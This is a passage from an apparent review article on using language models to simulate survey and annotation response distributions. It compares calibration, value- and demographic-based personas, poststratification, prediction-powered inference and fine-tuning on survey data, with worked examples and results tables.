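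Disagreement between models may be a better signal of human disagreement than any single model's uncertainty. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares how several models label the same texts. In the more reliable of the studies it covers, the average entropy of the models' labels was 0.18 bits where human coders agreed and 0.55 bits where they disagreed. Most models' answers also changed more often with the wording of the prompt on texts that divided people. Combining several models or prompts adds information that correcting one model's probabilities does not, so it could improve resolution as well as reliability.

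On opinion surveys, the evidence is also mixed. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) found that corrected log-probabilities gave the closest match in only 10 of the 24 settings tested. In Meister and colleagues' experiment, a fitted temperature halved GPT-4's distance from the survey answers but hardly changed Llama 3's.

On balance, the results suggest that correction is worth doing, but that a corrected model can still differ considerably from people on a particular question. Large gains appeared repeatedly when the model was very overconfident, and several experiments measured them on items outside the fitting data. However, the low correlations come from different tasks and kinds of model, and no experiment here found that recalibration alone raised them much. Newer models may do better, but one dataset is too little to establish that.

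Some of the missing knowledge may be inside the model but absent from its output. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) compares human disagreement with the activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer. In the most extreme case, a Gemma model, a probe that read the activations had a correlation of about 0.6 with human disagreement, while measures based on the logits reached at most 0.32. A correction that used activations would avoid the limit on corrections that use only the final probabilities. But it would need access to the model's internals, which commercial interfaces don't provide, and enough human answers to learn which activations go with disagreement.

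## Representing a specified group of people

All the corrections described so far start from the probabilities a model gives in response to a prompt. If the prompt names no group, both the original and corrected probabilities are the same for every group. The limit noted for constrained decoding therefore applies to all these corrections. By the triangle inequality, the model's error for at least one of any two groups is at least half the total variation distance between the groups' answers. On Meister and colleagues' question about alcohol, 95% of Pakistanis but at most 33% of Japanese called it morally unacceptable, so the model would be off by at least 0.31 for one of the two countries.

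One option is to fit a separate correction for each group. This requires human answers from every group, and it applies the same correction to all of a group's questions. A logit bias fitted for Pakistan, for example, could capture a general tendency to call things unacceptable, but not how that tendency differs between alcohol, gambling and divorce. The alternative is to specify the group in the prompt, so that the model's probabilities differ between groups before any correction.

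### Telling the model whose answers to give

The simplest prompt names a country and asks how a typical resident would answer. Persona prompting describes an individual, usually by age, sex, education and similar traits. A prompt can also include the group's real answers to a few other questions (few-shot prompting), or one respondent's earlier answers. Naming a country requires no human data, demographic personas require a census table, and prompts that include real answers require survey results.

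A single persona can't stand for a country, so researchers average over many. If $w_g$ is the share of the population that fits description $g$, the simulated share for answer $k$ is

$$q_k=\sum_g w_g\,p(k\mid g)$$

Many studies estimate $p(k \mid g)$ by asking for one answer per persona. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* argues that this wrongly treats each reply as a random draw from the answers such people would give. If a model picks the most likely answer for every persona, it loses the minority answers, as in the election surveys. Averaging option probabilities or stated percentages across personas is safer.

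### Weighting the personas

Weighting by $w_g$ comes from survey statistics, where it is called poststratification. According to *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling* (2007), it is meant to correct for known differences between a sample and the population. The method is to divide the population into cells, estimate the answer in each cell, and average the estimates, weighting each by its cell's actual share of the population.

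Suppose 30% of a country's adults are graduates, and a model answers a yes-no question for graduates and for everyone else.

| Group | Share of adults | People who say yes | Model's probability of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Everyone else | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Weighted average | | 0.495 | 0.490 |

With equal numbers of personas from each group, the model's figure would be 0.55. Weighting changes it to $0.30 \times 0.70 + 0.70 \times 0.40 = 0.49$, which is almost exactly right. But the model has doubled the gap between the groups, from 15 points to 30, and the total is accurate only because the two errors cancel. In an ordinary survey, the figure for each cell comes from people in that cell, so correcting the cell sizes removes much of the error. Here the cell figures come from the model, and weighting can't correct errors in them.

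The error was worse in a real case than in the invented one. In *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, Wu and Xiao (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option, on questions from Pew's panel of US adults. One question asked whether men and women are similar in their workplace abilities. For the panel as a whole, the model gave "similar" 61%, close to the survey's 63%. For men who described themselves as having traditional values, it gave 16%, but the survey figure was 56%. For other men, it gave 81%, close to the survey's 78%. The gap between the two groups of men was therefore 65 points in the model's answers and 22 in the survey. Adding the survey's dates to the prompt didn't fix this.

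Finer cells describe people better, but many soon have too few respondents. *Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors* (2019) crosses six census variables for the United States to get 2,577,744 possible cells, nearly all of which would be empty even in a large survey. In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), country separated people's values more than any other demographic trait did, and combining three traits left a little over 60% of the cells with the minimum of ten respondents. A large part of a language model's appeal is that it can generate answers for an empty cell as easily as for a full one, but the only way to check those answers is to find the people they are meant to represent.

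### Personas built from values

Demographic traits are only a rough guide to opinions. Abels and colleagues, whose mean-preserving correction was described under logit bias, built personas from people's values instead. They used the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which places societies on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. A person's answers to ten items in the World Values Survey determine their position on the map. They sampled real respondents from each country, had a language model turn each of a respondent's ten answers into a sentence beginning "You", and put the sentences in the prompt. They then averaged the probability of each answer option across the personas.

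The ten populations are the United Kingdom and nine at the edges of the map: Moldova, Taiwan, Japan, Iceland, Sweden, Puerto Rico, Colombia, Ghana and Jordan. When Gemma 4 was asked to answer as a typical human, its answers fell among the Catholic countries of Europe. Naming a country moved the answers towards that country, but not far enough.

Value personas predicted countries' average answers better than generic, country or demographic prompts for most combinations of model and country. The gains were largest where models had done worst, as in Ghana, so the gap between well-represented and poorly represented countries narrowed substantially. Prompts that listed the respondent's answers as examples did worse than the written descriptions. Adding nationality helped demographic personas a lot but value personas only a little, which suggests that the values already included most of the information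 that nationality would add.

The wording of the descriptions also mattered. A model told that someone opposes homosexuality may infer that the person is conservative in general. Abels and colleagues got lower errors when they instructed the model writing the descriptions to guard against such inferences.

Part of the gain in Ghana comes from having data on Ghanaians, because the personas contain answers that people in the target country gave to the same survey, and some of the test questions are closely related to the ten items. For example, someone's view of homosexuality is a good clue to their view of divorce. The comparison did not include a statistical model given the same ten answers. Error was also measured on the country's average answer, which does not show how much answers vary. The model's answers varied more than with country prompts but still clearly less than people's, so Abels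 and colleagues also had to correct the spread.

### From one questionnaire to another

Lee and Wang (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, went further and gave each persona a real person's answers word for word. They used 15 personality and attitude questionnaires that 2,058 Americans had completed. They gave a model one person's answers to one questionnaire and had it fill in another as that person. They did this for 40 people on each of 139 pairs of questionnaires, with three models.

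Without a persona, Llama 3.1 put 60% of its answers to a six-question scale on the midpoint and never used the second or fourth of the five options. The entropy of its answers averaged 1.24 bits, out of a possible 2.32. Giving the model people's answers to a personality test raised this to 2.01 bits, close to the 2.20 bits of real respondents. The variance looked about right even without a persona, because some answers were at the two ends of the scale. These figures come from one scale and one model.

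A higher temperature was not a substitute. For six pairs of questionnaires, Lee and Wang compared the correlation between people's scores with the correlation between simulated scores. The table gives the average gap between the two correlations.

| Temperature | Gemma 4 31B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's default | 0.406 | 0.254 | 0.228 |
| 0.2 higher | 0.461 | 0.334 | 0.275 |
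| 0.4 higher | 0.473 | 0.363 | 0.314 |

The match got worse with each increase in temperature for all three models. Temperatures below the defaults weren't tested, so the best setting could be lower than the default.

Lee and Wang's main result is that simulated correlations tracked human ones across the 139 pairs, with a correlation of 0.70 to 0.73 depending on the model. Traits that go together strongly among people therefore tend to go together strongly in the simulation. But individual personas did not closely match the people they were based on. The correlation between their scores averaged only 0.15 to 0.21. With answers to fourteen questionnaires in the prompt instead of one, Llama's average rose to 0.42.

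Even the headline number somewhat overstates how well the models did. It measures whether they got the direction and order of the correlations right, but the sizes were often far off, by 0.19 to 0.32 on average. With 40 people per pair, even a perfect simulator would be off by about 0.13 by chance. Lee and Wang sorted the pairs into four classes by how closely related the traits are. Judging from the spread they report, guessing each class's average human correlation for every pair in it would miss by 0.18 at most. That guess requires human data but no language model, and it would have come closer than any of the three models.

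They also compared three releases of Llama on 14 pairs, and the newest, Llama 3.3, did worst. It got the direction of the correlation right for 10 pairs, while each older release got 13 right. (They write that Llama 3.3 was worst on two of three measures, but in their table it is last on all three.) Fourteen pairs are too few to establish a ranking, but it would be unwise to assume that a simulation checked with one release will hold for the next.

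### Right shares, wrong combinations

Correlations between answers matter because a simulation can match a population's answers to each question separately and still misrepresent that population. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (Huang, Li and Shao, 2026) illustrates this with an example in which 60% of people are satisfied with their lives and 50% are happy.

| | Satisfied and happy | Satisfied only | Happy only | Neither |
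|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 45% | 15% | 5% | 35% |
| Each answer drawn separately | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Overly consistent personas | 50% | 10% | 0% | 40% |

Every row has 60% satisfied and 50% happy, so both simulations match people's answers exactly on each question alone. Over the four combinations of answers, the total variation distance from people's answers is 0.30 for the separate draws and 0.10 for the consistent personas. A charity looking for people who are neither satisfied nor happy would expect them to make up 20% of the population based on the separate draws and 40% based on the consistent personas.

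The shares do limit the overlap. If fractions $a$ and $b$ of a population give two answers, the fraction that gives both satisfies

$$\max(0,\;a+b-1)\;\le\;P(\text{both})\;\le\;\min(a,b)$$

which here allows anything from 10% to 50%. In Wu and Xiao's data, the shares of people with credit-card debt and with a car loan allowed an overlap of 0 to 40.6%. In reality 28.0% had both, and the model's figure was 16.1%. No correction to either question's share could have revealed the error.

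That figure came from trying a natural remedy, letting the model see its earlier answers as it fills in the questionnaire. If the model's conditional probabilities were consistent, the order of the questions wouldn't matter, since $P(b)\,P(c\mid b)=P(c)\,P(b\mid c)$. Reversing the order moved 8.8% of the probability for the debt questions and 11.9% for a pair of questions about race. By the triangle inequality, at least one of the two orders for the race questions had to be 0.06 or more from the truth. The actual distances were 0.31 and 0.24. Wu and Xiao chose their questions by hand and tested one version of one model, so their results show that discrepancies this large can occur, but not how often they do.

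Personas tend to err in the opposite direction, making opinions too consistent with one another. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real American respondents. The table shows their results on one survey, as multiples of the human figure.

| | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-6.1 Sol |
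|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between unrelated issues | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |
| Share of variance explained by party | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |
| Spread of answers within a party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Real voters, especially those who follow politics only loosely, often hold views that don't fit their party's line, but the simulated voters mostly keep to it. GPT-6.1 Sol, by far the most capable of the three models, showed this pattern most strongly, though it answered all the questions in one reply, which may have made its answers more consistent.

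Bang and colleagues then corrected each question so that its overall shares of answers matched the human ones. The excess correlation between unrelated issues fell only slightly, from 1.73 to 1.54 times the human level for Qwen and from 2.80 to 2.43 for Gemma. The correction keeps the personas in the same order on every question, so a persona that was most in favour of both climate policy and bank regulation before the correction still is afterwards.

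### Why noise is a poor cure

Raising the temperature does weaken these correlations, but for a bad reason. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between personas' average answers to two questions, and let $R$ be the share of the variance in each question's answers that comes from lasting differences between personas. The rest is random variation that would change if one asked again. If that variation is independent between questions, the observed correlation is

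$$r=\rho R$$

Suppose personas' views correlate at 0.40 and people's answers at 0.20. A temperature that lowers $R$ to 0.5 brings the correlation in the personas' answers down to 0.20, matching people's. But the same persona's answers to the same question on two occasions then correlate at only 0.5. That would be realistic only if half the variation in people's answers to pollsters were random.

Bang and colleagues found this in practice. One of their surveys questioned most people again after ten days, and 8.1% of answers had crossed from one side of the scale to the other. For Qwen's personas, the figure was 15% to 18% with higher temperatures, longer life stories or instructions to be diverse. A researcher using those personas to study how opinions change would find about twice as much change as really occurred. When Bang and colleagues made the personas answer as consistently as people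 do, the excess correlation returned.

This may also explain why a higher temperature hurt in Lee and Wang's experiment. Noise pulls all correlations towards zero, which helps only where they were too strong.

As a remedy, Bang and colleagues propose giving personas lasting quirks. Each persona gets a random level of interest in politics, a random set of values, and some issues on which it disagrees with its party. Personas that care less about politics disagree on more issues. The method builds the personas without using anyone's survey answers, but its last step adjusts the results to match each party's published shares. With consistency held near the human level, this method had the lowest correlation error in all six combinations of survey and open model. On the survey in the table, Qwen's error was 1.68 with these personas and at least 2.24 with ordinary personas made equally consistent.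 The error between two samples of real people was 1.10.

One can also fix the shares without touching the combinations. Huang, Li and Shao have a model generate complete questionnaires and then weight whole questionnaires until each question's shares match their targets. If $P(y)$ is the model's probability for a full set of answers $y$, the weighted version is

$$Q(y)\;\propto\;P(y)\,e^{\lambda_1(y_1)+\dots+\lambda_m(y_m)}$$

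where $\lambda_j(y_j)$ is a number for each answer to question $j$. This is a logit bias applied to entire respondents. It leaves the odds ratios between questions as they were, so the combinations are only as good as the model that proposed them. Theirs had learned from real people's complete questionnaires, and training of that kind belongs with the question of how much human data each method needs.

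*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) ran a separate test of how opinions vary between groups. It measured which answers rise and fall together across ten groups in the World Values Survey, such as Germans, women and conservatives. On this measure, two random halves of the real data had a correlation of 0.999, while persona prompts reached 0.16. A model trained on posts from each group's Reddit forums reached only 0.09, although it matched the shares on single questions better than persona prompts did. This is a good reason not to infer one kind of accuracy from the other. Both methods used the same small model from 2024, so newer models may do better.

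### For and against simulated respondents

The best evidence in favour comes from people who described themselves to researchers in detail. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and gave them long surveys. Claude Opus 5.5 then predicted their answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes. Given only demographic traits, it was right 60.4% of the time, barely better than predicting the most common answer for everyone (59.3%). Given the interview and survey answers, it was right 72.8% of the time. When the participants answered the questions again two weeks later, they repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time.

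The richer prompts also made the simulated population more like the real one. The spread of answers rose from 70% to 87% of the human level. The average strength of correlation between questions fell from 0.36 to 0.21, against 0.12 among the participants. The gap in accuracy between people with more and less education shrank from 6.9 points to 2.7. In economic games with real money, though, the extra information didn't help. Park and colleagues also warn that predicting individuals well doesn't guarantee that the simulated population will match the real one. Their results support this, since the correlations were still nearly twice as strong as among the participants.

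Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) report much less encouraging results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built a simulated twin of each participant from answers to more than 500 questions, then ran both the people and the twins through 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The correlation between a person's answer and the twin's averaged about 0.20. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random answers scored 0.63, the twins scored 0.748 and personas built from demographic traits alone scored 0.746. The twins' answers varied too little on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins were also less accurate for people with less education and lower incomes.

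The two projects used different models and asked different kinds of questions. Park and colleagues predicted answers about politics, religion and family from interviews and surveys that covered many of the same topics. Peng and colleagues asked about new topics, such as hiring by algorithm or sharing a particular article, and their mostly older models had to infer the answers from a personality test. Other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, gave similar results. Detailed records about people therefore seem to help most on questions similar to those the people have already answered.

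Peng and colleagues also found that the twins' average answer to a question was about as accurate as the average of ten randomly chosen people would be. This makes the twins useful for a first look at a draft questionnaire, but they can't replace a sample of a thousand people.

Where survey data already exist, a language model may add nothing. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models fill in a 68-question survey as Lithuanian employees, and scored how well the results reproduced the spread, correlations and other statistical properties of 263 real people's answers. The best model scored 0.81. A Gaussian copula, a standard statistical method that generates artificial respondents with the shares and correlations of a real sample, scored 0.82 after being fitted to other employees' answers. The real answers of the people the models were imitating scored 0.89.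 Including real employees' answers in the prompt didn't close the gap. A language model could still be useful for questions that no survey has asked, since a copula can't generate answers to those.

Stereotyping is the more serious objection, because averages hide it. In Wu and Xiao's data, the model's estimate for traditional men was off by 40 points, while its estimate for the whole panel was off by only two. The errors may be even larger for groups that appear less often in the training text. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites a study of Singapore in which simulated answers were more accurate for personas who were young, male, Chinese and Christian. Researchers have more reason to simulate groups that are hard to survey, but they also have fewer real answers from those groups to check the simulation against.

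## How much human data each method needs, and what fine-tuning adds

Researchers need human answers to check a simulated population and to fit most corrections. The number of answers a correction needs depends on how many parameters it has. The table lists each correction's parameter count for a survey of 50 questions with $K = 4$ options each.

| Correction | Numbers to estimate | In this survey |
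|---|---|---|
| One temperature | 1 | 1 |
| One set of logit biases for all questions | $K-1$ | 3 |
| A temperature and shared biases | $K$ | 4 |
| Dirichlet calibration | $K^2-1$ | 15 |
| Exact match on every question | $K-1$ per question | 150 |
| Exact match for each of 20 groups | $K-1$ per question and group | 3,000 |

A poll estimates the shares directly. If a share $p$ of the population gives an answer, the standard error from $n$ random respondents is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For a share near one half, that is 0.05 with 100 respondents and 0.016 with 1,000. Each respondent can answer all 50 questions, so one poll of 1,000 people estimates all 150 numbers in the fifth row. Estimating shares within groups to the same precision takes more respondents. If the 1,000 people were split into twenty equal groups, each group would have 50 respondents, and the standard error within a group would be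 0.07.

### Why an exact correction is circular

An exact correction for any question or group has to come from the survey the model was meant to replace, just as the logit biases that matched question A did.

Even fitting a temperature isn't worthwhile if it is only used on the question it was fitted to. With 100 people's answers to question A, the fitted temperature would typically be between 3.6 and 6, which leaves the model's answers at a total variation distance of 0.14 to 0.16 from the population's. Those 100 people's own answers would be only about 0.065 away on average, so it would be better to report them instead of the model's.

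Fitting a correction pays only if it carries over to questions that nobody has put to the population. For that purpose, it is better to ask many questions of a few people each than one question of many people. Suppose the best value of $1/T$ varies between questions with a standard deviation of $\tau$, and a single human answer measures it with variance $\sigma^2$. With $N$ answers spread evenly over $Q$ questions, the variance of the estimated average is roughly

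$$\frac{\tau^2}{Q} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}$$

For question A, $\sigma^2$ is about 0.3. If $\tau$ is also 0.3, the standard error of the average temperature is 0.30 with 1,000 answers to one question, but 0.05 with 20 answers to each of 50 questions. Even with more data, the average temperature will still be wrong for many questions because the questions differ.

The experiments described above needed more data than their parameter counts suggest. RBCorr's shared biases stabilized with about 100 questions but seldom transferred to another dataset. The 12-parameter map for abusive comments used thousands of labelled examples.

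### What a model is worth in respondents

Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, put models and polls on the same scale. A model is worth $r$ respondents if its average squared error equals that of $r$ people picked at random. Let $V$ be the sum of $t_k(1-t_k)$ over the answers, where $t_k$ is the population's share for answer $k$, and let $G$ be the model's squared error, both averaged over questions. Then

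$$r = \frac{V}{G}$$

On question A, $V$ is 0.685 and the uncorrected model's squared error is 0.364, so its answer is about as good as asking two people. A temperature of 5 lowers the squared error to 0.028, which raises the worth to 25 people. (One question is too few to judge a model by, but it gives an idea of the scale.)

Sixteen models estimated the percentage of people choosing each answer to 961 questions from seven older survey programmes. The estimates for the three smallest models came from their answer probabilities, rescaled with two constants fitted on other questions. The models' estimates were as accurate as a sample of 6 to 23 respondents. An even split between the options was worth 4 respondents, and another population's real answers to the same question were worth 10. On 250 questions from polls conducted after the models' training, the models were worth 7 to 49 respondents,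 but those polls came mainly from the United States and Western Europe, where all the models do better. On surveys of Africa and Latin America, even the best model was worth only 13 to 17.

Rescaling the estimates changed these figures only slightly. The large improvements from temperature scaling on overconfident probabilities therefore don't reliably predict its effect on the percentages a leading model states. Combining models didn't help much, because they tend to make the same errors. All 16 together provided as much information as 25 respondents on the older surveys.

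A researcher who has polled $n$ people can treat the model as $r$ more. If $\bar{x}$ is the share in the poll and $c$ is the model's estimate, the combined estimate is

$$\frac{n\bar{x} + rc}{n+r}$$

and on average it is as accurate as a poll of $n+r$ people. With $r = 23$, a poll of 100 becomes worth 123, and the standard error for a share near one half falls from 0.050 to 0.045. A poll of 1,000 hardly improves. The value of $r$ has to come from similar questions with known answers, and it is only an average. The worst tenth of the questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error.

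Real answers to other questions in the same survey helped more than extra models did. On 246 questions from a weekly US poll, Claude Fable 5.2 alone was worth 31 respondents. Adding the results of three other questions to its prompt raised that to 38, and adding results from half the survey raised it to about 50. Bang and colleagues also tried adding recent results from other pollsters on most of those questions, but this barely helped. The improvement was largest for groups within the population. The best model was worth 27 members of a group when it had only the group's description, but 163 when the prompt also gave the whole population's answers to that question. Estimating a group's answers this way is practical because a survey of ordinary size measures the whole population well but small groups badly.

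One of their corrections also shows when an error measured on one question is useful on another. Suppose a model predicts that 55% of people like one politician and 50% like a second. A poll finds that only 45% like the first, so the correction lowers the model's estimate for the second by the same 10 points, to 40%. If the model's errors on the two questions have the same average size and a correlation of $\rho$, this multiplies its squared error by

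$$2(1-\rho)$$

The correction removes 60% of the squared error when the correlation is 0.8, but makes the estimate worse when the correlation is below 0.5. Questions from the same battery, such as ratings of several politicians, are the most likely to have correlations above 0.5. Including real answers in the prompt also helped most on these questions.

### Rectifying an estimate with a small sample

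Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, combines a model with a small sample in a different way. Suppose a researcher polls 100 people and 56% say yes. A model then predicts the answers of those same 100 people from their descriptions, and the answers of 10,000 other people whose descriptions the researcher has but whom nobody has polled. It predicts 70% yes among the 100 and 66% among the 10,000. By the model's estimate, then, the sample happens to contain too many people of the kind who say yes, by about four points. Subtracting that from the poll gives

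$$0.56 + (0.66 - 0.70) = 0.52$$

The model's overall bias cancels. If it had overestimated yes by another 10 points for everyone, its two figures would have been 80% and 76%, and the result would still be 52%.

Trusting the model this much can be a mistake, so a later version, PPI++, multiplies the adjustment by a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. A weight of 0.5 gives 54% in the example, and a weight of 0 leaves the poll's 56% unchanged. The researcher estimates the best weight from the 100 people. When there are very many unpolled people, the variance at the best weight is

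$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(y)}{n}\,(1-\rho^2)$$

where $y$ is a person's real answer and $\rho$ is the correlation between real and predicted answers across individuals. The sample is then worth $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times its actual size. A correlation of 0.2, about what Peng and colleagues' digital twins reached, adds 4% to the effective sample. Doubling it takes a correlation of 0.71.

A model can reproduce a country's response distribution perfectly and still be no use for prediction-powered inference (PPI). If it makes the same prediction for everybody, its predictions have no correlation with individual answers. Giving predictions a full weight of 1 can even make the estimate worse. Suppose half of the people say yes, a model predicts yes for half of them and no for the rest, and the correlation between predictions and answers is 0.2. The variance of one person's answer is 0.25, but the variance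 of the difference between answer and prediction is 0.40. A weight of 1 would therefore reduce the effective sample size by more than a third.

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, found losses of that size. They estimated average calorie intake in a US diet survey and average answers to two Pew questions, using 100 human answers for each. Across their four ways of generating responses, a weight of 1 reduced the effective sample by 32% to 43% on average. The tuned weight increased it by less than 7% on average, and by 14% in the best case.

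Rectification with the tuned weight reduced the error in the simulated averages from between 35% and 86%, depending on the method, to between 3% and 5%. Most of that improvement came from the 100 people, whose average is an unbiased estimate without any model. The tuned weights averaged only 0.05 to 0.3, so the estimates were mostly those people's own answers.

*Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) reports similarly small gains across many more questions. PPI++ reduced the mean squared error by 3.6% on 68 questions about economic behaviour and by 1.5% on 133 questions from a US election study. The best weight on the model was zero for 26 of the 68 economic questions and 40 of the 133 election questions.

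They reduced the error further by varying the number of respondents per question. If $A_q$ is the variance that remains on question $q$ after making the best use of the model, and all questions are equally important and cost the same to ask, the best number of respondents is proportional to $\sqrt{A_q}$. A question with a remaining variance of 0.25 should get five respondents for every three on a question with 0.09. $A_q$ is unknown before the survey, so they used past surveys to predict it from the question's wording. This increased the total reduction in error to 11.4% and 10.5%.

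Most of the extra gain probably has little to do with the language model's answers. PPI++ removed so little variance that $A_q$ must usually be close to the ordinary variance of people's answers. That variance is low when people nearly agree on a question, so the question needs fewer respondents with or without a model.

### A pilot of 74 people

With a small sample of human answers, one can correct an average, put the answers in the prompt, or train a model on them. *Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared all three uses on a May 2020 survey of 1,466 South Koreans. Respondents rated the accuracy of 36 claims about COVID-19, half of them false, on a four-point scale. Choi and colleagues used 74 respondents as a pilot sample and predicted the ratings of the other 1,392 from their demographics, thinking styles, media habits and feelings about the pandemic.

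The study gave each person a discernment score, which is their average rating of true claims minus their average rating of false ones, and measured three kinds of fidelity. Marginal fidelity means that simulated scores are spread out the way people's scores are. Structural fidelity means that traits such as age and education are related to simulated scores in the same way as to people's scores. Individual fidelity means that each simulated respondent's score tracks the score of the corresponding real person.

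| Method | Structural agreement (higher is better) | Marginal distance (lower is better) | Individual correlation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, all claims at once | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Prompt, one claim at a time | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Five pilot examples, all claims at once | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Five pilot examples, one claim at a time | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Fine-tuned, writes its answers | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
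| Fine-tuned, with a classifier | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.37 |

Both fine-tuned versions used LoRA, which takes less compute than full fine-tuning because it freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. One version wrote each rating as text, and the other had a small classifier on top that gave a probability to each possible rating. The classifier version did best in all three columns, and the abstract of *Beyond the Mean* in the conference listing reports that it performed best on nearly every measure.

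This fine-tuned version's lead is uncertain. On structural and individual fidelity, its confidence intervals overlap those of prompting one claim at a time, which used no pilot data. On marginal distance, it clearly beat that prompt, but its interval slightly overlaps that of the prompt with five examples and all claims at once. The intervals also leave out variation from the choice of the 74 people in the pilot and from using a single training run. Fine-tuning alone can't explain the good result, since the other fine-tuned version was trained on data from the same people and did much worse.

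The best model also did badly for some groups. Its structural agreement was 0.85 overall but 0.40 among conservatives (interval 0 to 0.65). A random pilot of 74 people would contain only about 11 conservatives, which is very few to learn from.

Rectification with PPI made the four prompts' estimates nearly identical. For false claims, the estimates ranged from 1.77 to 2.06 before PPI and from 2.11 to 2.12 after it, against a true average rating of 2.04. For true claims, the range narrowed from 2.98–3.45 to 3.07–3.09, against a true average of 3.13. Presumably each corrected estimate mostly reflected the pilot's own average, as one would expect with such a small sample. The correction moved the worst prompt's estimates closer to the true averages and the best prompt's slightly further away.

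Researchers can't use the same people's answers for both fine-tuning and rectification, so they have to divide the sample. A model that has memorised the pilot answers makes no errors on the pilot, so PPI has nothing to correct, however wrong the model is about everyone else. Krsteski and colleagues tried different divisions of 1,000 answers to the diet survey and got the lowest bias with 200 for training and 800 for rectification. The estimates were off by about 1.2% on average when at most 200 answers went to training, and by 3.0% when 600 or more did. Moving answers to training improved the model, but it increased the effective sample by only about 1%. That can't make up for the smaller rectification sample, because a sample of 200 has twice the standard error of a sample of 800.

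### Training on thousands of survey questions

Fine-tuning makes more sense when the training answers come from old surveys, because the researcher doesn't have to collect them. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained models on how 22 groups of Americans answered 3,229 questions from Pew's panel, which made about 70,000 examples. Each prompt described a group and asked a question, and training reduced the KL divergence between the group's actual distribution of answers and the model's probabilities for the option letters.

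The models were tested on about 500 Pew questions from other waves of the panel and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the groups' real answers.

| Model | Pew, best prompt | Pew, fine-tuned | General Social Survey, best prompt | General Social Survey, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
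| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.194 | 0.113 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.175 | 0.115 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |
| Uniform guess | 0.178 | – | 0.208 | – |
| Resampled human answers | 0.031 | – | 0.033 | – |

Fine-tuning cut the distance by about a third to two fifths on questions the models had never seen, and it worked as well on the second survey as on the first. The paper reports a reduction of up to 46%, but the figures in its table give at most 42% against the best prompt. Fine-tuning worked almost as well on groups outside the training data. For Llama-2-7B, it closed 43% of the gap between prompting and resampled human answers for these groups, compared with 47% for groups in the training data. This is stronger evidence of transfer than there is for any of the post-hoc corrections.

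The fine-tuned models were still about three times as far from the real answers as a fresh sample of people would be, and adding data improves them slowly. Training on a quarter of the data produced 72% to 78% of the improvement from the full set. Suh and colleagues estimate that reducing Mistral-7B's distance from the real answers from 0.096 to 0.07 would take a training set 25 times as large, or about 80,000 questions. They also trained only on opinion questions. When Krsteski and colleagues trained a model on the same data and then asked it about people's diets, its estimate of average calorie intake was off by 181%.

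Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, did the same for whole countries. They trained on 6,841 answer distributions from the World Values Survey, covering 46 countries and 150 questions. They held out some countries and some questions to test each kind of transfer separately. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence for the post-trained Llama-3-8B. For the middle column, the fine-tuned model's prompt named a random other country instead of the correct one.

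| Test | Prompt only | Fine-tuned, wrong country | Fine-tuned, right country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known countries, new questions | 0.415 | 0.244 | 0.223 |
| New African countries, known questions | 0.350 | 0.174 | 0.119 |
| New African countries, new questions | 0.411 | 0.249 | 0.217 |

New questions were much harder than new countries. This is a problem for anyone hoping to avoid a survey, because people in dozens of other countries have already answered the "known" questions.

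The middle column matters more for matching a particular population. On new questions in African countries, the divergence fell by 0.194 in total, but it fell by 0.162 even with the wrong country in the prompt. Less than one fifth of the improvement therefore came from knowing which country was answering, and the rest came from learning how people in general spread their answers. The fine-tuned models' predictions also varied less between countries than people's answers do.

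Some of the improvement may not have required fine-tuning. Averaged over all the tests, fine-tuning on surveys reduced the post-trained Llama's divergence from 0.387 to 0.177. The pretrained version of the same model scored 0.235 with no training on surveys, so about 70% of the reduction only brought the post-trained model down to where the pretrained one began. If post-training had made the model overconfident, fitting a temperature, which is a single parameter, might have achieved part of that reduction. Neither Cao and colleagues nor Suh and colleagues included a fitted temperature in their main comparisons, though it is the obvious simple alternative to fine-tuning.

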